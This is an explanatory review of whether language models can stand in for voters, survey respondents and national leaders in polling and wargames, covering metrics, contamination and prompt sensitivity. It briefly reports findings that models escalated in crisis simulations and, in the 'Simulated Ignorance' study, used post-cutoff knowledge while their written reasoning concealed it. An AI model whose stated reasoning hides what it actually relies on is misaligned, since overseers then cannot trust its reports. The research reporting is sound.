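# Can language models stand in for human decision-makers in policy and strategic forecasting?

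## What does it mean for a language model to stand in for a decision-maker?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. Companies train these models on vast amounts of human writing, and in the 2020s researchers, polling firms and defence analysts began to use them as substitutes for people. They describe a voter, a leader or a government to the model, ask it a question, and treat the output as a guide to how the real one would answer. A model used this way is a simulated respondent, and the description is its persona. The practice has spread through opinion polling, market research, psychology and wargaming (exercises in which players act as decision-makers in a conflict or crisis).

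Suppose an analyst wants to know how a foreign cabinet would respond to a naval blockade of its main port. She writes a prompt that names the country, lists the ministers and their known positions, describes the past week's events and asks for the cabinet's decision. The model writes that the cabinet sends warships to escort merchant vessels and protests at the United Nations. She runs the same prompt a hundred times. The cabinet sends escorts in 70 answers, negotiates in 25 and attacks the blockading fleet in 5, so she tells her superiors that there is a 70 percent chance the cabinet will send escorts.

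The last step is the problem, because the 70 percent describes the model's output under one prompt. A thousand more runs would make that figure more precise, but they would not make it a better estimate of what the cabinet would do unless the model's answers already vary the way the cabinet's decisions would.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a real exercise of this kind. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University set fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives against a Russia played by off-the-shelf ChatGPT 4.0. The crisis began with a Russian drilling platform anchored under naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The model was prompted to weigh strategic priorities, the influence of Russian institutions and the risk of escalation, then issue one national decision in each of five turns. When Norway tried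 to board the platform, the model responded with a package of measures: armed coast guard vessels to block the approach, a protest to the Security Council, a ban on Arctic crude exports, staged footage that cast the boarding as aggression, and deniable underwater operations.

The attachés and outside Russia specialists recognised this mix of pressure and deniability as Russian practice, but they also found some expected behaviour missing. The simulated Russia made no direct nuclear threat, sent no personal message from one head of state to another, and never reacted out of proportion. Wolfe traces this partly to the general habits of language models and partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia as a set of weighted institutions, with no profile of Vladimir Putin's own style. Some of the restraint in the results was therefore an assumption the designers had built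 into the prompt. The experts could judge only whether the moves were plausible, since there was no actual Russian decision to compare them with.

### How a model answers as a persona

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a model generates text. The model takes the text so far and assigns a probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the analyst's text ends with "The cabinet votes to", the model might give "escort" a probability of 0.5, "negotiate" 0.3 and "strike" 0.05, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. If the software draws "escort", every later token depends on it, and the text goes on to explain why escorts were the sensible choice.

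A persona prompt is text placed before the rest of the model's input. It shifts the probabilities of everything that follows, but it does not commit the model to a particular decision-maker. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A model that plays the answerer need not have settled on an object at the start. If the guesser gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that is equally consistent with all the earlier answers. Personas work the same way. "A 45-year-old woman from Ohio" fits many characters, and each run draws one of them. In principle this is what a pollster wants, because repeated draws should reproduce the variety of real people who fit the description.

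Whether a language model can stand in for a decision-maker depends on its training, which has two broad stages. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that the first stage, learning to predict text from books, news and web forums, produces a "base model" that can simulate many characters. To predict how a speech by Barack Obama continues, for example, the model needs some working model of Obama. In the second stage, called post-training, developers train the model further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". This stage includes preference tuning, which trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. The paper argues that post-training refines one of the base model's characters, the helpful Assistant that users of commercial chatbots meet.

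This matters for imitation because most people who simulate respondents use tuned models. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a tuned model told to answer as a Republican may in effect be an Assistant playing a Republican, which narrows the range of Republicans it portrays. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, and tuning might instead make output less varied without the model playing an Assistant at all.

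Tuning can also make models worse at predicting people outside opinion polls. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, and measured the probability that each model assigned to those responses. In three families of openly available models, the base version predicted responses better than the tuned version in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of tuning, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. However, a model that researchers had tuned on human experimental data predicted people better, even in tasks it had not been trained on.

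Binz and colleagues also tested persona prompts. They added each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results before the transcript. This barely changed how accurately the model predicted that participant's answers. A persona can therefore shift the average of a simulated group without helping to distinguish its members, and analysts should not assume that each biographical detail they add to a prompt improves accuracy.

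### Imitating, forecasting and deciding

The analyst with the blockade could instead have asked the model to forecast the probability that the cabinet orders escorts, or asked it what her own government should do. Published work often fails to distinguish these two tasks from imitation, but a good result in one of the three is no evidence that a model will do well in the others.

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared imitation with direct forecasting on 59 questions about economics from a Pew Research Center survey. For imitation, each model gave interview answers one at a time, and the researchers added them up. For forecasting, the model stated the percentages directly. When the base version of one mid-sized model imitated respondents, about 27% of its answers would have had to change to match the human shares, compared with 43% for the tuned version. The tuned version was better at forecasting,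 missing by about 19 points compared with 22 for the base version. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger commercial model tested only as a forecaster, missed by 14 points.

An even split across the four possible answers would have missed by 27, so on this measure the better imitator did no better than a respondent who picks at random, though it did do better on a second measure that gives credit for near misses. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reviews earlier research that points the same way. Tuned models keep giving the same answer when asked for a random draw, but they describe the right distribution when asked for that. Anyone who needs only the overall percentages should probably ask the model for them directly instead of simulating people. Imitation is useful when the user needs something percentages leave out, such as objections in a voter's own words or a cabinet's reply to a move that nobody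 planned for.

A model can also be asked to recommend or make the decision itself. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of US European Command feeding a model data on Russian troop movements and asking it for deterrent options. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an AI security council with a human one in a game about a Taiwan Strait crisis. The human council sent escorted ships through a Chinese blockade, and China backed down. The AI council acted more cautiously, and China invaded. CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* also tests what models recommend. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, found some escalation in every model it studied and warns governments against handing such decisions to models.

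All of this concerns the quality of the model's own choices, where a departure from human behaviour may be an improvement or a danger. If the model is instead meant to imitate human decision-makers, a departure is an error, even if it makes a simulated cabinet wiser than the real one.

### Whom the models imitate, and why

Language models most often stand in for the public. In silicon sampling, a researcher gives the model thousands of demographic profiles, one at a time, and collects the answers as a synthetic survey sample. A model can also stand in for one real person as a digital twin, which is built from detailed data about that person, such as earlier survey answers or a long interview. Modellers have to simulate leaders from speeches and biography instead, because leaders rarely give interviews to foreign analysts. The CIA has built a chatbot for its own staff that answers as foreign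 leaders.

For a committee, the modeller can write one persona per member and let them argue, or ask for one decision from the whole body, as the Arctic game did. A crisis team also faces an opponent and time pressure. It is less clear whom the model stands in for in this case, because human players in a wargame are themselves stand-ins for officials. A model that matches the players perfectly could still decide differently from a real cabinet.

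The most obvious motive for replacing people with a model is money. QOSHE's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026) cites a provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Few people now respond to surveys. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, from a company that sells surveys, puts the share of Americans who complete a pollster's interview at 0.5 to 2 percent. A model answers within seconds and doesn't drop out. Wargame designers face similar problems with people. Wolfe notes that expert "red teams", who play the adversary, are expensive, hard to scale and limited by the availability and biases of a few analysts.

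Simulation is most appealing, and hardest to check, when researchers cannot ask the people being simulated. A hostile cabinet will not answer a survey, and the public cannot report how it reacted to a policy that no government has adopted yet.

### From Red Agents to synthetic panels

People tried to simulate human decisions with computers long before language models existed. For John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign, an American firm built a program called the People-Machine, which divided voters into 480 categories and predicted how each would respond to the candidate's positions. Later that decade, researchers tested Crisiscom, a simulation of national leaders in a confrontation, by simulating the Kaiser and the Tsar during the week the First World War broke out.

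The largest Cold War effort to automate wargames aimed mainly to make them repeatable. *Automated War Gaming* (Shukiar, 1985) describes a 1978 Pentagon advisory review that found human wargames rich in context but impossible to reproduce. Different teams responded differently to the same scenario, and a team that had finished a game could not cleanly replay it from an earlier choice, because it already knew what had happened. *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) describes the RAND Corporation's solution, which was to replace the teams with programs: a Red Agent for the Soviet Union, a Blue Agent for the United States and a Scenario Agent for everyone else. Nobody knew how Moscow would behave, so the designers built several versions of each superpower, named Ivan 1 and Ivan 2 for the Soviet Union and Sam 1 and Sam 2 for the United States. An Ivan program could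 contain an incorrect model of Sam, use it to plan, and revise it as the simulated war went on.

Those agents ran on written rules, so an analyst who distrusted Ivan 1 could find the offending rule and change it. Language models can take any situation that someone can put into words, but the assumptions behind an answer lie in billions of numbers that no analyst can read through. Earlier automation had concentrated on quantitative games. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) presents Snow Globe, a system that can run a free-text game from scenario to post-game analysis, with humans taking part at any stage or not at all.

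The term "silicon sampling" dates from 2023, when Lisa Argyle and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 answer as the participants in American election surveys. Companies soon took up the method. *AI polls are fake polls*, an April 2026 article on the forecasting site Silver Bulletin, reports that the start-up Aaru had reached a valuation of $1 billion and that the established firms Qualtrics and Ipsos were developing synthetic panels. Aaru gives its simulated people news they would be likely to read, while its competitor Electric Twin uses clients' own data and averages predictions from several models and prompts. In March 2026 Axios reported, based on Aaru's simulation, that a majority of people trust their doctors and nurses, but did not mention that these people were language models.

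### What advocates and critics expect

The boldest advocates expect simulations to replace polls. Cameron Fink, a co-founder of Aaru, predicted in 2024 that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election, a forecast that the Silver Bulletin article mocked in April 2026. Ben Warner of Electric Twin makes a smaller claim, that polls and simulations are different tools for different jobs. Binz and colleagues criticize current models but hope that better ones will let governments anticipate how people will respond to a policy before it takes effect. In a War on the Rocks article on wargaming, the contributors call the newest models revolutionary but also list biases, invented facts and unearned confidence among their faults. Davis (1989) had already seen "revolutionary" potential in rule-based models in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*.

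Critics first object to calling simulated responses "data", because a poll collects new information, whereas a simulation rearranges what its makers and its training text already contained. In the Silver Bulletin article, the forecaster Nate Silver argues that a campaign that has stopped talking to a small group of voters will not notice if their opinions shift. Silver's own forecasts depend on polls, but the argument holds regardless. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* warns of "epistemic collapse", in which opinion research is no longer grounded in the people it is supposed to describe. Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research*, also take the risk seriously but point out that survey research has adapted to disruptive technology before.

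*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that crisis games played only by language models are a category error. Panda and Reddie hold that a wargame exists to study human judgment under pressure, including the reasons players give and how members of a group persuade each other to make a choice, whereas a game between models produces data about models. They support using models to write scenarios, help human players think through an adversary's options and sort the notes afterwards. Their argument shows that a model's move is not an observation of human behaviour. The move might still predict what humans would do, but only comparison with human decisions can settle that.

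Some researchers would decide whether to use a model in place of people based on the stakes. Claudio Novelli, who studies digital ethics at Yale, told Karpas (2026) in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* that a political party might reasonably use simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming, where a mistake would do little harm, but he would not use one to decide whether the party enters an alliance.

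## How can we tell whether a simulation matches people?

A simulation can match people's average answer and fail in almost every other way. For example, the analyst's hundred blockade simulations could be right about the most likely decision and badly wrong about how often a cabinet attacks. The average is the easiest thing to match, followed by the spread of answers around it, the whole distribution, the relations between answers to different questions, and finally the answer of one particular person.

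### The average, the spread and the distribution

Suppose a pollster asks how the government should respond to a blockade, on a scale from 1 (concede) to 5 (attack). Twenty percent of people choose each answer. But 90 percent of the simulated respondents choose 3, 5 percent choose 2, 5 percent choose 4, and none choose 1 or 5.

Both averages are exactly 3. Researchers usually score averages by mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between the simulated and human figures across questions. Here the error is zero, so the simulation looks perfect. But "mean absolute error" can also refer to other calculations, such as the average gap in the share choosing each answer, which is 28 points in this example. Readers therefore have to check which figures a study subtracts.

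The standard deviation measures spread as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For the human respondents, the average squared distance is 2, so the standard deviation is 1.41. In the simulation, nine in ten respondents answer 3 and the rest are one step away, so the average is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.32. Dividing the simulation's standard deviation by the human one gives about 0.22. A ratio of 1 would be a match, and anything lower indicates homogenisation. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) instead compares variances, which are the squares of standard deviations. On that measure, the simulation described here has only 0.05 of the human spread.

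A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the distributions match either. If 25 percent of simulated respondents chose 1, 50 percent chose 3 and 25 percent chose 5, the mean and standard deviation would both match the human figures exactly, even though no simulated respondent chose 2 or 4. Detecting this error requires comparing the shares for all five answers.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
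| People (%) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Simulation (%) | 0 | 5 | 90 | 5 | 0 |
| Gap | 20 | 15 | 70 | 15 | 20 |
| People, running total | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Simulation, running total | 0 | 5 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Gap in running totals | 20 | 35 | 35 | 20 | 0 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps between the shares:

TV = ½ Σ |H(i) − M(i)|

H(i) is the human share for answer i and M(i) is the simulated share. Here the gaps add up to 140 points, so the distance is 0.70, and 70 percent of the simulated answers would have to change to match the human distribution. As Grief-Albert and colleagues note, the distance is also the largest difference between the human and simulated probabilities of any single event. Here that event is "the respondent chooses 3", which has a probability of 90 percent in the simulation and 20 percent among people.

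Total variation ignores how far apart the answers are. A simulation that moves a tenth of respondents from "attack" to "concede" scores 0.10, the same as one that moves them a single step to 4. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average number of steps that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. On an ordered scale, it equals the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals. In the example that is 0.20 + 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 1.10 steps. It suits scales, but answers with no natural order, such as political parties, are better compared with total variation.

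The simulation includes neither the most hawkish fifth of people nor the fifth who would concede, whichever measure the pollster uses.

The same failure occurs with real data. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 2010 experiment in which 52 Koreans in their twenties stated how many packs of instant noodles they would buy under each of twelve promotions. It compared ten models with some deliberately crude predictors. One predictor gave every respondent the human average for the promotion, so its error on the mean was zero, but its Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 2.67 packs. Another ignored the promotions and always returned the pooled human distribution, and its distance was only 0.64 packs. Checking only averages would therefore have ranked these two predictors in the wrong order. The best model's distance was 1.47 packs, though the pooled distribution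 was unusually hard to beat because the promotions changed people's purchases only modestly.

The choice of distance can also make a simulation look closer to people. Many papers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares each distribution with the average of the two. The five-point simulation has a divergence of 0.44, so a paper that defines "similarity" as one minus the divergence would report 0.56. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which simulated surveys of security experts, found that models looked consistently closer to the humans on this measure than on the chi-square distance.

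The distance between simulated and human responses is easier to interpret when compared with the distance between two groups of real people. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) split 85 participants into random halves 2,000 times and compared the halves. On a questionnaire about whether people get what they deserve, with scores rescaled to 0–1, the halves were typically 0.05 apart in Wasserstein distance, while simulated samples averaged 0.19 from the human data. On a second scale, which measured gut feelings about racial groups, the figures were 0.03 and 0.07, so the simulations came much closer to the ordinary variation between groups of people.

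### Relations between answers

People who hold one opinion tend to hold certain others, and a simulation can match people's answers to each question separately while getting these links wrong. Researchers usually check the links by comparing correlations, which run from −1 to 1. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* calculates the correlation for every pair of questions and compares the human results with the simulated ones. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) also compares how much of the variation in answers is explained by a respondent's group among real and simulated people. A higher share in the simulation is a sign of caricature. In a Singapore study, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) found that the simulated averages were moderately faithful, but the answers varied too little and the structure of opinion was distorted.

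Cummins's results show that these levels are only loosely related. He generated simulated samples in 252 ways, varying the model, its settings, the demographic detail and how the prompt presented the questions. The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 among the humans but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. For the just-world scale, the configurations that ranked participants more accurately tended to reproduce the human correlation less accurately.

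Some of this error, however, comes from the human data. When Cummins used one half of the participants to predict the correlation in the other half, the typical error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulations. Eighty-five people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, so a small human sample can make a simulation look better or worse than it is.

### One person's answer

For individuals, the usual score is accuracy, the share of a person's answers that the model reproduces exactly. People sometimes change their answers when asked again later, so researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers.

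Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 Americans the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On items from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, participants repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5, given only a person's demographics, matched 60.4 percent of that person's answers, which is 76 percent of the rate at which participants matched themselves.

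But a majority-answer baseline, which gives everyone the most common answer to each question, scores 59.3 percent, or 75 percent after the same division. The demographic persona scored about one point higher.

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a fairer measure called "completeness", which is the share of the gap between a naive baseline and the best achievable score that a model closes. With the majority answer as the baseline and retest agreement as the best score, the demographic persona closes (60.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or about 5 percent of the gap. Twins built from interviews and surveys close about two thirds of it. The twins are therefore much better than the persona by this measure, while the simple ratio (92 percent against 76) makes the two look similar.

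Retest agreement, or how often people give the same answer when asked again, is a yardstick that a model could in principle beat. Someone who answers yes on four days out of five will match their earlier answer 68 percent of the time, but a model that always predicts yes for that person will be right 80 percent of the time.

The majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, matters most when opinion is lopsided. If 90 percent of people distrust political parties, a program that predicts "distrust" for everyone is 90 percent accurate but identifies none of the people who trust them. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) reports accuracy above 90 percent on Chilean questions about trust in institutions and warns of this "accuracy paradox." That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the share of Chileans who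 gave the most common answer.

Researchers can set a tougher baseline with a lookup table that predicts each person's answer to be the most common one among real people with the same demographics. On US attitudes, Chen and colleagues found that this table was right 58.9 percent of the time, and the best of four language models tied with it. A statistical regression reached 62.2 percent. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models got between 17 and 25 percent right when asked for a single answer, compared with 39 percent for the table. The same models closely reproduced the overall American distribution when asked to state it as percentages, so a good aggregate score is not evidence that a simulation can tell individuals apart.

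Scoring a simulation on how closely it matches individuals can favour one whose answers are too similar. In the five-point example, suppose neither of two simulations can tell who holds which view. One draws its answers from the true, even distribution and misses each person by an average of 1.6 steps. The other, whose answers cluster around 3, misses by only 1.22, because 3 is never more than two steps from anyone's view. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that, in practice, changing a prompt can bring answers closer to individual respondents while pushing the overall distribution further from the human one.

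Liang points to a similar trap in a study of economic games by Mei and colleagues, who found that a randomly chosen move by a model was more typical of human play than a randomly chosen move by a human. Suppose 60 percent of players share their money and 40 percent keep it. A randomly chosen person's move matches that of 52 percent of players on average. A model that always shares matches 60 percent, so it scores as more typical than a person even though it never keeps the money.

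### Skill or memory?

These scores mean little if the answers were in the model's training data. Verasight describes a study from the 2024 campaign in which a chatbot filled in survey responses for the 2020 presidential election. The simulated results had a correlation above 0.9 with the real ones across the states and showed the right winner, but the 2020 results were widely available online by then. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025), which simulated German voters in the 2017 election, acknowledges that the result was probably in its models' training data. Published totals are enough to help a model match the result, even if it hasn't memorised any individual voter's responses.

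This problem, called contamination, affects every backtest (a test on events that are already over). Researchers usually check for it by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes came after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, because they had more relevant background on events close to their cutoff. An auditor would have read those higher scores as a sign of leaked answers.

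A backtest score mixes forecasting skill, legitimate recent knowledge and memory of the outcome, and Zhang and Stadie prove that collecting more scores can't separate them. They use the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a model averages 0.10 on past events, its score without memory of the outcomes could be anywhere from 0.10 to 1, and adding more past events doesn't narrow that range.

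Even a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort the result. Suppose that, without any memory, a model would have given a 40 percent chance to an event that then happened, for a squared error of 0.6² = 0.36. If memory raises the forecast to 70 percent, halfway to the truth, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09. In Zhang and Stadie's model, the distortion is largest for outcomes that surprised forecasters at the time and that the training text covers heavily. Famous crises fit that description, so a replay of the Cuban missile crisis is a particularly poor test of whether a language model can predict leaders' decisions.

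Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instructed nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The instruction closed 48 percent of the performance gap between questions whose answers the models could have memorised and questions whose answers they could not, and 33 percent in politics and geopolitics. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, so reading it would not have revealed that they were using later knowledge. Some of the remaining gap may reflect recent background knowledge rather than remembered outcomes, but the instruction should have stopped the models from using either.

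Search tools can also leak information about later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a date-limited search that returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, which was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

An out-of-sample test avoids all this by having the model predict outcomes that haven't happened yet. Researchers fix the model, the prompt and the scoring rule, record the predictions, and wait for the results. They also need a baseline and enough separate outcomes to distinguish skill from luck. The University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* describes a small test in which researchers had six models vote as 42,265 synthetic residents on the day of a British by-election. Four of the six predicted that Reform UK would win, but Labour won with 54.8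 percent of the vote. A single election can't establish how often such simulations fail, however many synthetic ballots the models cast. The 2026 US Senate elections offered more outcomes to test.

When waiting is impractical, unpublished human data are the next best option, so Moon and colleagues used an unreleased noodle experiment. Zhang and Stadie also suggest checking for a sudden jump in error at the model's training cutoff, since error should rise gradually if the model has not seen the outcomes. Another check they suggest is to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events.

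Even a clean test only shows how well a simulation works in situations like the ones tested. Liang argues that an economic theory carries over to new settings because its logic constrains its predictions, and that nobody has shown a comparable constraint inside language models. Success at forecasting elections is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast the course of a naval blockade.

### Prompt wording and model version

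A score for how well a simulation matches people applies only to the model, prompt and settings that produced it. When Moon and colleagues gave models the same facts about each respondent as a structured list instead of in sentences, the average correlation with the human pattern rose from 0.72 to 0.80. Changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, moved one of Cummins's simulated correlations from 0.24 to zero. When he reran part of the 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues in 66 defensible ways, the match between human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, also report severe sensitivity to wording across 18 models.

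*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) found only small differences in results between four similar instructions to answer consistently, so the problem is not universal. However, the models were given half of each person's real answers, which probably reduced the effect of the instructions.

Repeating a prompt doesn't show whether a simulation matches people. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, two of three models gave nearly identical answers to the vaccine questions across ten runs. The simulated security experts' answers were just as stable, but they still differed from those of real experts.

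Having so many possible configurations also makes it easy to find a match by luck. In Cummins's split-half test, at least one configuration beat the human half in 99.7 percent of the splits, although on average fewer than half of the configurations did. A researcher who tunes a prompt until it fits should test it on human answers not used in the tuning.

Researchers also need to repeat the test when the model changes. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that companies change deployed models without announcing it, that the changes are not always improvements, and that most studies report results from a single version. Park and colleagues found that when Claude Opus 5.5 answered as demographic personas, the standard deviation of its answers was only 0.70 times that of human answers. The older GPT-4o showed little of this narrowing.

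### Which measure suits which use?

A pollster who wants one national figure can focus on the error in that figure. In *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, Gligorić proposes a target of less than 5 percent relative error. She also asks how much simulated answers add to human ones. In her illustration, adding 10,000 simulated answers to 100 human ones improves precision by about 15 percent, roughly as much as surveying another 15 people would.

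A message designer may need to know only which of two messages persuades more people. If a simulation overstates support by ten points under both messages, the error cancels out. The noodle study gives some reason for optimism, because the best model's brand choices across promotions had a correlation of 0.96 with people's choices. But *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) warns that prompts with the same meaning can produce different simulated answers, so the designer should check that the winning message still wins when the prompt is reworded.

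Forecasters of rare decisions need accurate probabilities for unlikely outcomes, but most summary scores barely reflect errors in them. Suppose real cabinets attack in 5 percent of blockades, and a simulation replaces every attack with an escort but is otherwise perfect. The total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions is only 0.05. The forecaster should compare the share of attacks directly and use a scoring rule that heavily penalizes misplaced certainty, such as the logarithmic score, which is −ln(p) when an event with forecast probability p happens. Lower scores are better. If the cabinet does attack, a forecast of 5 percent scores 3.0 and a forecast of 0.1 percent scores 6.9. Their Brier scores are much closer, at 0.90 and 1.00.

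No scoring rule can make up for having too few human cases to compare against. If the true chance of an attack in each crisis is 5 percent, there is a 36 percent chance that twenty comparable crises would include no attacks. A simulation that never produces an attack would then appear to match history perfectly.

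## Do simulated publics match real polls?

Public opinion is a good place to test simulations because researchers can compare them with real people's answers to thousands of poll questions and with election results. Simulated samples do best on questions that pollsters ask constantly, such as whether people approve of the president. The better samples come within a few points of a real poll. On newer or less common questions, they can miss by more than ten points.

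### Early results from American elections

Interest in the method took off with a study of votes. Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, used thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies, an academic survey, from 2012 to 2020. They turned each person's survey answers into a short written description, gave it to GPT-3 and had the model predict that person's vote. The predictions matched the votes people reported about 90 percent of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*

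*AI-generated survey data*, an overview of such studies, lists correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between simulated and reported votes, but notes that the method failed for independents. The descriptions given to GPT-3 included each person's party, and most Americans who identify with a party vote for it. Suppose 45 percent of voters are Democrats, 45 percent are Republicans, and 95 percent of each group vote for their own party. The remaining 10 percent are independents who split evenly. Assigning every partisan to their party's candidate and flipping a coin for each independent would be right 90.5 percent of the time. A match of 90 percent could therefore mean that GPT-3 had learned little about voters beyond what their party implies. It had at least learned the link between party and vote from ordinary text, but independents are harder to predict because they have no party to go by.

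In the same year, Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions that language models express with answers to Pew surveys. According to *AI-generated survey data*, the answers of every demographic group in the surveys were closer to those of the public as a whole than any model's were. Preference tuning made the match worse. Verasight also cites the study as evidence that simulation works much better for majority groups, especially white Americans, than for others.

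Bisbee and colleagues (2024) tested whether simulated answers could support the analyses that social scientists do with surveys. They had ChatGPT answer "feeling thermometer" questions, which ask how warmly a person feels towards a group on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers use such answers to estimate relationships, such as whether older people feel warmer towards the police after accounting for income and party. In the simulated data, 48 percent of these estimates were wrong. Some had the opposite sign, which would lead a researcher to conclude, for example, that older people feel cooler towards the police when they actually feel warmer. The same prompt also gave different results over three months.

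### Much-polled questions and new ones

Verasight has run the longest series of tests on newer models. The company sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in simulations doing badly. Its reports are still informative, partly because they also show where simulations did well.

For the first report, Verasight polled 1,500 American adults and had several language models answer as the same people. It covered national figures, subgroups, individual answers and questions outside the models' training data. Two of the questions, on approval of Donald Trump and the "generic ballot" (which party's candidate people would support for Congress), were among the most familiar in American polling. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the results. The simulated figures were off by 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. Even the best model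 overstated disapproval of Trump and almost never answered "don't know", although about 3 percent of people did.

The choice of model therefore changed the results by up to 19 points on questions with widely published answers. Subgroups were even harder to estimate, with an average error of about 8 points for the main demographic groups. For Black respondents, the error on Trump disapproval reached 15 points. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, errors could reach 30 points in the smallest groups.

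Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes Trump approval as both frequently asked and highly polarised, and either could make the question easy for a model. The training data may include so many polls on Trump's approval that the model can reproduce the figure without simulating anyone. Or the model may do well even without data from recent polls, because a persona's party nearly settles the answer. A model that relies on partisanship might also do reasonably well on a new policy that divides people by party, but one that relies on memorised polls would have nothing to draw on. Verasight's comparison of familiar and unfamiliar questions doesn't separate these two explanations.

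In Verasight's study of digital twins, a simulation called THESEUS missed a real poll by 2.1 points on Trump approval and 1.8 on the generic ballot, but by as much as 12.8 points on questions that were newer or had attracted less attention. Verasight also tried newer models, combinations of models and live news, but none helped and some made the answers worse. The failure of live news is discouraging because recent information is the obvious remedy for questions that postdate a model's training.

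Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a poll of randomly chosen humans, the same increase would shrink the margin of error from about 4.4 points to 1.4. A larger simulated sample, like repeated runs of the blockade prompt, only gives a more precise estimate of how the model responds.

Errors in different groups can also cancel out in the national figures, which makes a simulation look more accurate than it is. THESEUS was off by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but by only 6.6 for the sample as a whole. Verasight attributes this to the model pulling every group towards an even split. Suppose a country is half Democrats and half Republicans, and that 90 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans disapprove of the president. A simulation that gives 76 and 24 percent is off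 by 14 points for each party but gets the national figure of 50 percent exactly right. The national figures would no longer match in an election where one party's supporters turned out in greater numbers.

The model also hardly ever gave some answers that real people chose. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* covers subjects outside election polling, such as how often people deliberately take a break from digital devices. Where respondents could tick several options, some options drew more than 5 percent of people but fewer than 1 percent of simulated respondents. A ministry that used the simulation to list the public's objections to a policy could miss one held by 5 percent of adults, which is 13 million people in a country with 260 million adults.

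### Whose opinions the simulations get wrong

Pew Research Center reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. Its study, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), compared synthetic surveys with high-quality opinion polls and found that surveys built from digital twins estimated public opinion poorly. They were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew also has a stake in the question, since it is one of the best-known producers of human surveys, but it does not share Verasight's methods or panel.

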